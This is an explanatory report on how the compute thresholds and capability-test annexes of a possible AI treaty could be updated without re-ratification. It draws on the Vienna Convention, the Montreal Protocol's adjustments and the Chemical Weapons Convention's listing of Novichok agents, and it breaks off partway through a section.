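# Updating the technical annexes of an AI treaty without new ratification

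## Ratification, technical annexes and why they go out of date

A treaty is a written agreement, binding under international law, between the states that consent to it. Treaties on technical subjects often have two parts. The main articles set out the parties' obligations to one another and the institutions they share. A technical annex contains the lists, numbers and measurement rules, such as the chemicals that inspectors look for or the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel.

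An international agreement on dangerous AI would need a technical annex stating how much computation a developer may use to train a model, how to count it, and which tests the model must undergo. Such figures go out of date quickly, but changing a treaty ordinarily requires every state to accept the change separately, often through its legislature, which can take years. Some existing regimes have found quicker ways. No AI treaty with a technical annex is known to be in force, so the evidence on how one might work comes from treaties on other subjects, European Union law, and drafts by researchers and campaigners.

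### How a treaty comes to bind a state

After negotiators settle a treaty's text, governments sign it. For most major treaties, signing commits a state to little more than refraining from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the act by which a state, usually after approval at home, accepts a treaty or an amendment as binding. In the United States, for example, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have voted for it. The treaty then enters into force when it meets the condition set in its text, typically a certain number of ratifications.

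The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets rules for treaties, distinguishes a "contracting State", which has consented to be bound by a treaty whether or not it is in force, from a "party", which has consented and for which the treaty is in force. A state can remain a contracting State for decades without becoming a party. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States signed it, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. Most of the world's states have ratified the treaty, but because it is not in force, none of them is a party in the Vienna Convention's sense.

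### The default rule on amendments

An amendment has to go through the same process as the original treaty. Article 39 of the Convention allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement, and Article 40 sets the rule for multilateral treaties. Whoever proposes an amendment must notify all the contracting states, and each of them may take part in deciding what to do about it. The amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a state that does nothing remains bound by the treaty as it stood before.

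A hypothetical treaty between three states, A, B and C, forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. (FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the individual calculations that a computer performs to train a model.) A and B ratify an amendment that lowers the limit to 10^23, but C does not. The new limit applies between A and B. The old limit still applies between C and each of the others, because the old text is the only one that both sides have accepted. If A now lets a developer carry out a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, it breaks its promise to B but not to C. A developer in C can carry out the same run, and neither A nor B has any legal ground for complaint. A fourth state that joins later becomes a party to the amended treaty and also, in its dealings with C, to the unamended one, unless it declares a different intention. If fewer states accept each successive amendment, six versions of the treaty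 will be in force side by side after five amendments.

For some treaties this is a tolerable nuisance. An extradition treaty works between pairs of countries, so what C has agreed with others matters little to A and B. With a limit on dangerous training runs, what C has agreed matters more, because an accident or an escape in C could harm people in A and B as much as one at home. A and B may also put off ratifying the lower limit while C's developers can work under the higher one, and C may be waiting for A and B to ratify first.

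However, Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so drafters can write a different rule for all or part of a treaty. Everything in the following sections depends on that freedom. In this report, "fast-track revision" means any procedure that changes an annex for states without a new ratification. A state that ratifies a treaty containing such a procedure also ratifies the procedure, and so consents in advance to changes whose content it does not yet know.

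### Why drafters separate annexes from articles

Treaties put technical lists in annexes partly so that negotiators and specialists can work at different speeds. The diplomats and lawyers who negotiate the articles can often agree on a principle long before the specialists agree on a list. The more important reason is that an annex can have its own amendment rule. States that would never let a majority rewrite their basic obligations may let a majority change a number in an annex.

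An annex is ordinarily as binding as the treaty's articles, and the label alone does not make it easier to amend. If the treaty lays down no special procedure for amending the annex, the default rule applies and every correction to a table needs a new round of ratifications. The ease of updating an annex therefore depends on the treaty's revision clause, and these clauses differ a great deal. They can be compared by asking four questions.

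- Who decides? It may be all the parties together, a majority of them, a technical committee, or an executive body to which they have handed the power.
- Whom does the decision bind? Some procedures carry every party along, including those that voted against. Others let a state stay outside if it speaks up in time.
- What may it change? Lowering a figure already in the annex is a smaller power than adding an activity that nobody had restricted before.
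- How long does it take? The honest measurement runs from the proposal to the day the change has legal effect, with notice periods and time for objections included. The date of the vote alone can flatter a slow procedure.

A government will more readily accept being outvoted on a measuring rule than on the scope of a prohibition, so the decision rules that most easily override objections will probably come with the tightest limits on subject matter.

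### What an AI annex might hold

The most familiar candidate is a compute threshold, a limit on training stated in FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes such thresholds as an "initial filter", because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Compute is also easier to police than capability, because it comes from physical chips that inspectors can find and count, and the supply chain for those chips is concentrated.

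The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set widely different compute thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set a treaty threshold at 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25, also the figure in the EU's AI Act. The highest of these is ten thousand times the lowest. Several proposals set more than one threshold. Bilge's would reserve development above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it for everyone above 2.5 × 10^25.

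Any of these numbers would go out of date. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models that it once covered. If a dangerous model takes 10^24 FLOP to train today and a new method halves the compute needed, the same model takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP and falls below a limit of 10^24 without anyone having broken a rule. The link between compute and capability is also an observed regularity, not a law of nature, as critics of compute thresholds have stressed. Other measures have problems too, since a model's architecture is hard to quantify and there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data.

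A threshold also means little without a rule for what compute to count. Researchers dispute whether to count only pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, or also the compute that developers spend on improving a model afterwards and on running it. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a book that argues against building superhuman AI, shows how detailed such a rule has to be. Like the draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it is a private proposal that no government has adopted. It treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training runs, and any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Chips can calculate with shorter or longer numbers, and calculations with shorter ones need fewer resources. Under the draft, a developer therefore counts either the operations actually performed or their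 equivalent in a 16-bit format, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to bit length, as it is in the draft's measure of chip performance, then 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers equal 5 × 10^23 on 16-bit numbers. The developer has to count the full 10^24, so switching to shorter numbers does not lower the count.

Hardware limits could accompany the compute threshold. The same draft covers any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which it rates at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second each. At full theoretical speed, which no real training run reaches, 16 H100s would take about 73 days to reach the threshold of 10^23 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Faster chips would not shorten these times for a cluster at the limit, because the draft counts total capacity rather than the number of chips. Better algorithms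 would make the times less reassuring, because the same number of operations could then produce a more capable model.

If Anyone Builds It plainly anticipates revisions to its draft treaty. According to a footnote, the 16-chip limit is twice what the book had called clearly safe, and other articles provide for changing the limits over time. Bracketed notes leave a more exact definition of AI chips, and a fuller list of the equipment used to make them, to an annex yet to be written. But the 16-chip figure is in the article on definitions, so changing it would fall under the default rule unless a revision clause covered the articles too.

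Capability tests are harder to write down. They check whether a model can do particular dangerous things, such as mounting cyberattacks, deceiving people or copying itself to other machines. They are meant to measure the danger directly, while compute only approximates it. But Scholefield and colleagues reported in early 2025 that nobody yet knew how to make these tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that rewording a prompt could change the results considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had also warned that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a model which cannot answer questions about biology is probably no help in building a bioweapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. He would prefer conclusive tests, such as a randomised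 trial of whether non-experts could really make a weapon with the model's help. Any tests named in an annex today would therefore need replacing as the science improved, even if the models did not change.

The last candidate is a list of restricted research. If Anyone Builds It includes a definition that names methods such a list might draw on: model architectures, optimisers, data curation, ways of splitting work across many chips, and training algorithms. The definition ends by noting that new methods may be created. This is the difficulty with a list, because one that omits the method everyone has moved to restricts nothing important, whereas a number can be wrong by a factor of two and still do some good.

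### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are not close to negotiating a technical annex. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024, but that treaty sets out broad principles and contains no compute threshold that would need updating.

The main development between the two leading AI powers came in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The two governments' statements also differed in wording, with Beijing calling it the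 "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports. Those practices could one day supply material for an annex on capability tests, but so far the dialogue is an exchange of views. Bessent also reported an understanding between the two presidents that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains it.

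The US government opposes anything more formal. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Earlier in the autumn, a White House official had said that the US would press the G20, the group of major economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Opposition to new bodies directly affects annexes because most forms of fast-track revision need a standing body to meet, vote or receive objections. At home, the administration has preferred promises from companies. The Associated Press reported in September that leading technology firms had signed a White House accord to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and contains no obligations between states that could be ratified.

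Other governments and the United Nations want more. At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants it within a year. This is a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

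A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester" pact on keeping AI under human control. According to *العالم أمام نقطة تحول* (Al Bayan, 2026), the pact's themes include independent evaluation of models and a duty on developers to report risks and incidents, but it remains a British proposal with no binding force. Few people know what legal form Burnham has in mind. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos.gr), which summarises reporting by Politico, describes a plan to hold private talks first and reach an agreement at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027.

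## How the Montreal Protocol binds all parties by majority decision

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, and halons, once used in fire extinguishers. The Protocol has 198 parties, and Jehn (2026) credits it with reducing the substances it was meant to manage by almost 100 per cent.

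The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten a limit on a listed chemical by majority vote. This change, called an adjustment, binds all parties, including any that voted against it. Few treaties give a majority this much power over dissenting states.

### From assessment to legal effect

The procedure for adjusting limits under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) begins with a scientific assessment. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess their limits at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information from expert panels that they convene at least a year beforehand. The parties can adjust a limit only on the basis of one of these assessments, but they need not follow the experts' recommendations.

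A proposal then goes to the Protocol's secretariat, which sends it to every party at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus, meaning adoption without a formal objection. If that fails, they may vote "as a last resort", and adoption then requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting.

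The UN Secretary-General, who as depositary keeps the treaty's official records, notifies all parties of the result. The adjustment becomes binding on every party six months after that notice, unless the decision sets another date. A party cannot exempt itself from the new limit by objecting. It can avoid the limit only by leaving the whole Protocol, which requires a year's notice.

Most of the early adjustments took effect eight to ten months after the parties adopted them. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the parties adopted the first set in London on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991. The second set, adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992, took ten months, based on the effective date in a United Nations handbook. The depositary's notice for the third set, adopted in Vienna,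 appears in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). The depositary must notify parties "forthwith" under the Protocol, but this notice went out two months after the meeting, so most of the changes took effect eight months after adoption. A proposal must also circulate for six months before adoption, so the whole process took at least 14 to 16 months, not counting the assessment.

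### Who can block an adjustment

Under the original 1987 rule, an adjustment needed two-thirds of the votes and the support of parties representing at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Industrial countries used most of the CFCs, so together they had a veto. The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* used a similar weighting to protect its main commitment, a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. The parties could call off that cut only by a two-thirds vote representing two-thirds of consumption, a higher threshold than the one for tightening the limits.

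In 1990 the parties adopted the London Amendment, which replaced the consumption test with the double majority. The amendment's text, the UN Environment Programme's *Annex II* (1990), defines the developing-country group as developing countries that consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person each year. Under the new test, a country's influence no longer grows with its consumption, and neither group can impose an adjustment on the other.

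In practice, requiring separate majorities of developing countries and of other parties protects whichever group is smaller. Suppose 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries. If all 110 vote for an adjustment and the other 40 vote against, it exceeds the two-thirds threshold of 100 votes but fails because it lacks a majority among the 40. If 70 developing countries and 35 others vote for it, it passes. The separate majority of developing countries makes no difference with these numbers, because once 55 of them are opposed, at most 95 votes remain in favour, which is less than two-thirds.

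The smaller group in an AI treaty would be the states where companies develop the most advanced models. If negotiators copied the 1987 rule but substituted computing capacity for chemicals, the United States would probably hold a veto by itself. The London rule would give the leading AI states a veto as a group, and each state's power to block a decision would depend on the group's size. If the group were only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each could block, but in a group of ten the other nine could outvote either one. The United States and China would therefore care a great deal about which other states counted as leading AI states.

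The parties could not change the voting rule through an adjustment. They had to amend the Protocol. The amendment needed ratifications and entered into force only in August 1992.

### Which changes need ratification

The power to adjust is wide within its scope. A government that ratified the Protocol in 1988 had promised to halve its CFC consumption. The London adjustments required complete elimination by 2000, and the Copenhagen adjustments moved that date to 1996 and ended halons in 1994. No parliament had to ratify either change, even though both meant closing down an industry.

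The parties can also correct each chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of a standard CFC. Countries multiply tonnes by this figure to work out how much of their allowance they have used. In 1995 the parties lowered the figure for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, so 100 tonnes would count as 60 towards a country's limit instead of 70.

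An AI annex could include a similar multiplier to offset improvements in algorithms. If methods had become twice as efficient since the treaty was signed, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would count as 10^24 and remain controlled. This multiplier would be harder to set than the one for methyl bromide, whose properties chemists can measure with the same result in every country. The gain from a new training method varies with the task and the developer, who may keep the method secret.

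The parties cannot add a chemical by adjustment. Article 2(10) requires them to use the amendment procedure in the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a 1985 framework treaty separate from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The parties may adopt an amendment by vote, but it then needs ratification. The 1987 text included a sentence under which decisions on new substances took effect after a two-thirds vote. The London Amendment deleted that sentence, which removed any argument that a vote alone could extend the list.

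The Protocol therefore tightly limits which chemicals a majority can regulate over other parties' objections, but hardly limits how strictly it can regulate them.

*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) reproduces a depositary notice covering adjustments and an amendment adopted at the same meeting that September. The adjustments would bind all parties six months after the notice. The amendment would enter into force on 1 January 1999 at the earliest, provided 20 parties had ratified it by then. After its entry into force, it would apply to each further party 90 days after that party ratified it. The heading on this copy describes the adjustments as not in force for the United States, which is hard to reconcile with Article 2(9). The heading may refer to the amendment, which the United States had not yet ratified.

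Governments also treat adjustments and amendments differently at home. The Council of the European Communities noted in its *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* that, of the London package, "only the amendment needs to be approved". An adjustment must still take effect in national law. The United States arranged for this in advance by statute, and a federal court examined the statute's limits in *NRDC v. EPA*.

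### HCFCs in 2007 and HFCs in 2016

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which harm the ozone layer less. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 brought HCFCs under the Protocol. The terms set in 1995 required developing countries to freeze their HCFC consumption in 2016 and end it by 2040.

At a meeting in Montreal in September 2007, the parties adopted an adjustment that moved developing countries' deadline for phasing out HCFCs from 2040 to 2030. It took effect in May 2008 without any ratifications. The change was large because developing countries' use of HCFCs was growing quickly. The parties softened it with a small allowance for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report on the Protocol's annual meeting, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), these countries may use an average of 2.5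 per cent of their 2009–2010 level each year until 2040. Delegates reviewed the allowance in July 2025 and left it unchanged.

Adjustments bind all parties, but they can only change controls that a state has already ratified. A state that had never ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, for example, had no HCFC limit for the others to adjust. This no longer matters much for the older amendments, since 197 parties have ratified all of them.

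Manufacturers in turn replaced HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These do not harm the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. They were not on any of the Protocol's lists, so controlling them required an amendment, which the parties adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. It entered into force on 1 January 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it. The United States had not yet done so. Its Senate approved the amendment in September 2022, and the government deposited its ratification on 31 October, six years after the Kigali meeting. In November 2026 allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified. The 22 that had not included Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine.

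The subject explains part of this gap in speed. The 2007 decision sped up what states had already promised to do, while Kigali extended an ozone treaty to gases that do not harm the ozone layer. Many governments would have wanted to put that step to their parliaments even if the rules had not required it. The amendment also set 1 January 2019 as the earliest date it could enter into force, so the first two years of the delay were planned.

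The London package allows a cleaner comparison, because the parties adopted an adjustment and an amendment for closely related chemicals at the same meeting. The adjustment bound all parties in March 1991. The amendment entered into force 17 months later, in August 1992, and bound only the states that had ratified it. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 did not enter into force until 2002, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003). The parties still have to seek ratifications regularly, and UNEP's index of decisions lists one on the state of ratification at most annual meetings from the early 1990s to 2025.

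Industry twice moved to substances outside the existing controls, first from CFCs to HCFCs and then to HFCs, and each time the parties needed an amendment to control the new substances. Each move took the chemical industry years because it had to build factories, whereas an AI developer might change its training method in months.

### Seven sets of adjustments and no known vote

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, listed in UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The adjustments at most meetings covered several chemicals, and the table gives one example from each meeting.

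| Meeting | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs to end by 2000 instead of falling by half |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End date for CFCs moved from 2000 to 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide, until then only frozen, to end by 2010 |
| Montreal, 1997 | End date for methyl bromide moved from 2010 to 2005 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on CFCs that industrial countries still made for developing ones |
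| Montreal, 2007 | End date for HCFCs in developing countries moved from 2040 to 2030 |
| Quito, 2018 | Small amounts of HCFCs allowed for uses such as servicing fire-protection equipment |

The end dates for CFCs and methyl bromide apply to industrial countries, and developing countries had later dates. The change in the last entry loosened a limit, which Article 2(9) also permits. A majority that can lower an AI threshold can also raise it, unless the drafters allow changes in only one direction.

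There is no known vote on any of these adjustments. The 1995 and 1997 notices record that the parties adopted the changes but give no vote count. That is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with how the parties behave on other matters. In November 2025, a dispute over one committee seat kept the closing session of their annual meeting going late into the night. They called a special meeting in Bangkok the following July rather than settle it by vote. Around 150 parties were represented there, according to UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026). Uzbekistan had withdrawn its candidacy by then, and the meeting elected Azerbaijan and four others by acclamation and closed after 50 minutes.

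The threat of being outvoted may lead governments to bargain for better terms, such as the servicing allowance of 2007, when under a pure consensus rule they could simply refuse. Alternatively, the majority rule may have had very little effect, because the parties have adjusted only what everyone was prepared to accept. The published record does not show which explanation is right, since nobody can observe how the same negotiations would have gone without the possibility of a vote.

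The Protocol is good evidence that states will accept the principle of majority decision in advance, and that changes adopted under it take effect quickly. It is much weaker evidence that the United States or China would stop a training run because other countries had outvoted them, since the record contains no case of a large state losing a vote and then obeying.

### Which of the Protocol's advantages AI would share

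A fast procedure does not explain why the parties kept agreeing on how to use it. Jehn argues that the Protocol's lessons do not transfer straightforwardly even to climate change, another atmospheric problem. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists money, accessible alternatives, reliable monitoring and capable institutions as necessary for the Protocol's continued progress. The small number of producers and the rules on trade also helped at the start.

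In the 1980s a few chemical companies, most of them in industrial countries, made nearly all the world's CFCs. Governments knew who they were and could negotiate with them. The AI industry is similar today, since few companies can afford the largest training runs and the supply of advanced chips is concentrated. But unlike CFC plants, AI training would get cheaper with each further year of better algorithms, which would add to the number of developers a treaty had to reach.

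Substitutes probably mattered most. In 1987 industry had no ready replacement for many uses of CFCs and expected any replacement to be expensive. The treaty's timetable gave companies a reason to develop alternatives, and as these arrived the parties could bring the dates forward. Some producers stood to profit from the new chemicals. AI has no obvious equivalent. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a less capable model cannot do everything that a more capable one can, and customers and governments want the extra capability. Systems built for a single purpose, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, could replace general models in some uses, but they would not satisfy a government that wants the most capable general model because its rival may have one.

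The Protocol also gave states a reason to join by requiring parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from states that had not. The London Amendment extended this to states that had joined the Protocol but not accepted the controls on a particular chemical, so a country that refused an amendment could lose its trade in that substance. An AI treaty could restrict trade in chips in a similar way, as long as the states that make them were parties. This would work less well on a country that could make its own.

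The London Amendment created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. It also lets a developing country notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations because funding or technology has not arrived. The other parties may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter. These terms make it easier for a developing country to accept a procedure that lets other parties tighten its limits.

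The Fund is not guaranteed the money it needs. An assessment panel estimated its needs for 2027–2029 at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, allAfrica reported during the November 2026 negotiations. The parties agreed on $695 million, about 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate, and only $360 million was new money. A year earlier, the United States had repeatedly objected that the previous round was too large, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

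An AI fund could pay for inspectors, or give poorer countries access to models they had agreed not to build, but it could do little about the main holdouts. The ozone fund helps countries that lack the means to comply, while the states with the largest AI industries are rich and would give up a possible economic and military lead. That loss would also be hard to compensate, because nobody can put an agreed price on a model that was never trained, whereas an engineer can work out the cost of converting a refrigerator factory.

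The last advantage is the three standing panels of experts, which assess the science of the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. They report regularly, so the parties do not have to start every negotiation by arguing about the facts. The panels can also find that national reports are wrong. In 2025 they told the parties that atmospheric measurements implied far higher emissions of the gas HFC-23 than countries' reports could explain. The gap was between 9.6 and 13.3 thousand tonnes, and the panels could not identify its source.

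AI has the beginnings of such a body in the International AI Safety Report, for which a large group of researchers reviews the evidence on advanced AI at the request of governments. The group does not advise treaty parties and has no thresholds to revise. Governments could fairly easily set up a standing panel for that task, even before agreeing on any limits. *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*, a Stimson Center case study, identifies measuring outcomes as one of the things that made the Protocol's parties accountable. This would be harder for an AI panel, which would depend on chip records, inspections and what developers chose to report, whereas the ozone panels can sample the air without any government's permission.

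## How the Chemical Weapons Convention changes its schedules when no state objects

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty in force since 1997, lets its parties add chemicals to its schedules without ratification. Under its no-objection procedure, a recommended change binds all 193 parties if none of them objects within 90 days. If any party objects, the proposal goes to a meeting of all the parties, which can still adopt it. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a majority of parties can tighten the limit on a listed chemical, but adding a new one requires a ratified amendment.

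States could accept this because the Convention's lists do not determine what it forbids.

### A ban that does not depend on the lists

Under Article II of the Convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research into protection against such chemicals, and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. Diplomats call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's lists, and waterworks use it in bulk, but a state that drops it on a town has used a chemical weapon. Investigators reported that chlorine was used as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, according to CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie. Syria and Russia dispute the finding.

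Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to their introductory text, which is reproduced in *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that implements the Convention. A party that agrees to a new entry therefore accepts more reporting and inspection, but its basic promise stays the same. A new entry under the Montreal Protocol would extend the promise itself, which helps explain that treaty's stricter rule. Like the Convention, an AI treaty could define its prohibitions by purpose, though a model's purpose may be harder to establish than a nerve agent's.

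### What listing a chemical triggers

The Convention's Annex on Chemicals has three lists, called schedules. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, an Indian government guide from National Authority CWC, negotiators chose the chemicals for their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value. Schedule 1 has the strictest controls. It contains the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin, along with key ingredients for making some of them, and these have few or no civilian uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now used to make plastics.

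OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out what a Schedule 1 listing requires. A state may work with these chemicals only at one small production facility, one facility for protective purposes, and laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins there, conclude an agreement on how inspections will run, and admit inspectors. Each year it must report on the previous year's activities by 31 March and on its plans for the next year by 2 October. It must also give notice before sending any of the chemicals to another party. The OPCW monitors whether states submit their reports, for example in its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

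None of these Schedule 1 duties applied to a laboratory studying an unlisted nerve agent for protective purposes, even if the agent was as deadly as VX. Inspectors may visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, but under lighter rules meant for ordinary industry.

### The time limits in Article XV

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes ordinary amendments very difficult. A third of the parties must call for a special conference within 30 days of receiving the proposal. At that conference, a majority of all parties must vote in favour and none may vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment, so a delay in one of them can hold it up for everyone. The amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained, 30 days after the last of these ratifications.

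The no-objection procedure covers changes to the annexes that are purely administrative or technical. All changes to the schedules go through it. The drafters excluded two sections of the annex on confidential information and the rules on challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice anywhere on another party's territory. A government would be unlikely to accept that the rules for searching its military sites could change because no state objected within 90 days.

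Only a party can start the procedure. It sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who forwards it to all parties and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 parties, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection, so the two periods overlap. The parties must acknowledge the recommendation within 10 days and have 90 days after receiving it to object. If none objects, the recommendation takes effect, whether it was for adoption or rejection.

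If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year, decides at its next session "as a matter of substance". The parties first seek consensus. If they fail, they wait 24 hours and then decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. An objection therefore only delays the change unless more than a third of those voting oppose it. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Convention requires no second majority within any group, so the states with the largest chemical industries have no special protection.

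After approval, the Director-General notifies the parties. The change enters into force 180 days later, unless the Council has recommended or the Conference has decided on a different period. No party can opt out. An uncontested change takes about 360 days if the Council takes all the time it is allowed. Half of that is the final notice period, which the parties could shorten in an emergency.

### From Salisbury to The Hague

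On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret during the Cold War. The Convention's schedules did not list it. Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was very probably involved, which Russia denied. On 30 June the same chemical poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom died.

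States began to discuss a change to the schedules within weeks. Guatemala raised Article XV on 4 April, according to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Two weeks later Russia suggested that the Director-General draft a change. But the Director-General had no power to propose one, and six more months passed before a state did.

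The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia responded six weeks later with a package of five groups. Both proposals covered the Salisbury agent. The Council recommended the first proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it. The Council rejected the Russian package in a vote, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

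The dates below come mainly from the OPCW Conference's two decisions, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

| Step | Time limit | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
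| Council's decision | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019, in favour | 25 February 2019, against |
| Objection | 90 days from receipt of the recommendation | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| Notice to all parties | None | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notice | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

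Russia objected to the joint proposal a few days before the period for objections ended. On the same day, Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package, which ensured that both proposals would go to the same Conference. The four sponsoring states held talks over the summer, and Russia submitted a revised version on 24 September. By the time the Conference met, the United States and Britain had publicly welcomed Russia's changes to the disputed fifth group. The chair put both proposals to the parties together, nobody asked to speak, and the parties adopted both by consensus.

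The joint proposal entered into force 600 days after it was submitted. Without Russia's objection, it could have done so about eight months earlier, in mid-October 2019.

The February vote also exposed a gap in Article XV, which provides for the Council to recommend adopting or rejecting a proposal but does not say what happens if it cannot agree on either. The sources leave unclear whether this happened with the Russian package. Kelle writes that the Council decided to reject it, CWC Coalition reports only that the Council did not adopt it, and the Conference's decision refers neutrally to the "outcome" of the meeting. The difference could have mattered, but Burundi's objection made it irrelevant. The drafters of an AI treaty should say what happens when the committee is deadlocked, since that is likely with any proposal that divides the leading AI states.

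### Why a bargain was possible

The three Western sponsors obtained a broad listing of two chemical families. The chemicals in each family share a core, but their side chains vary and can be up to ten carbon atoms long. Even with only straight chains included, the listing covers thousands of possible chemicals.

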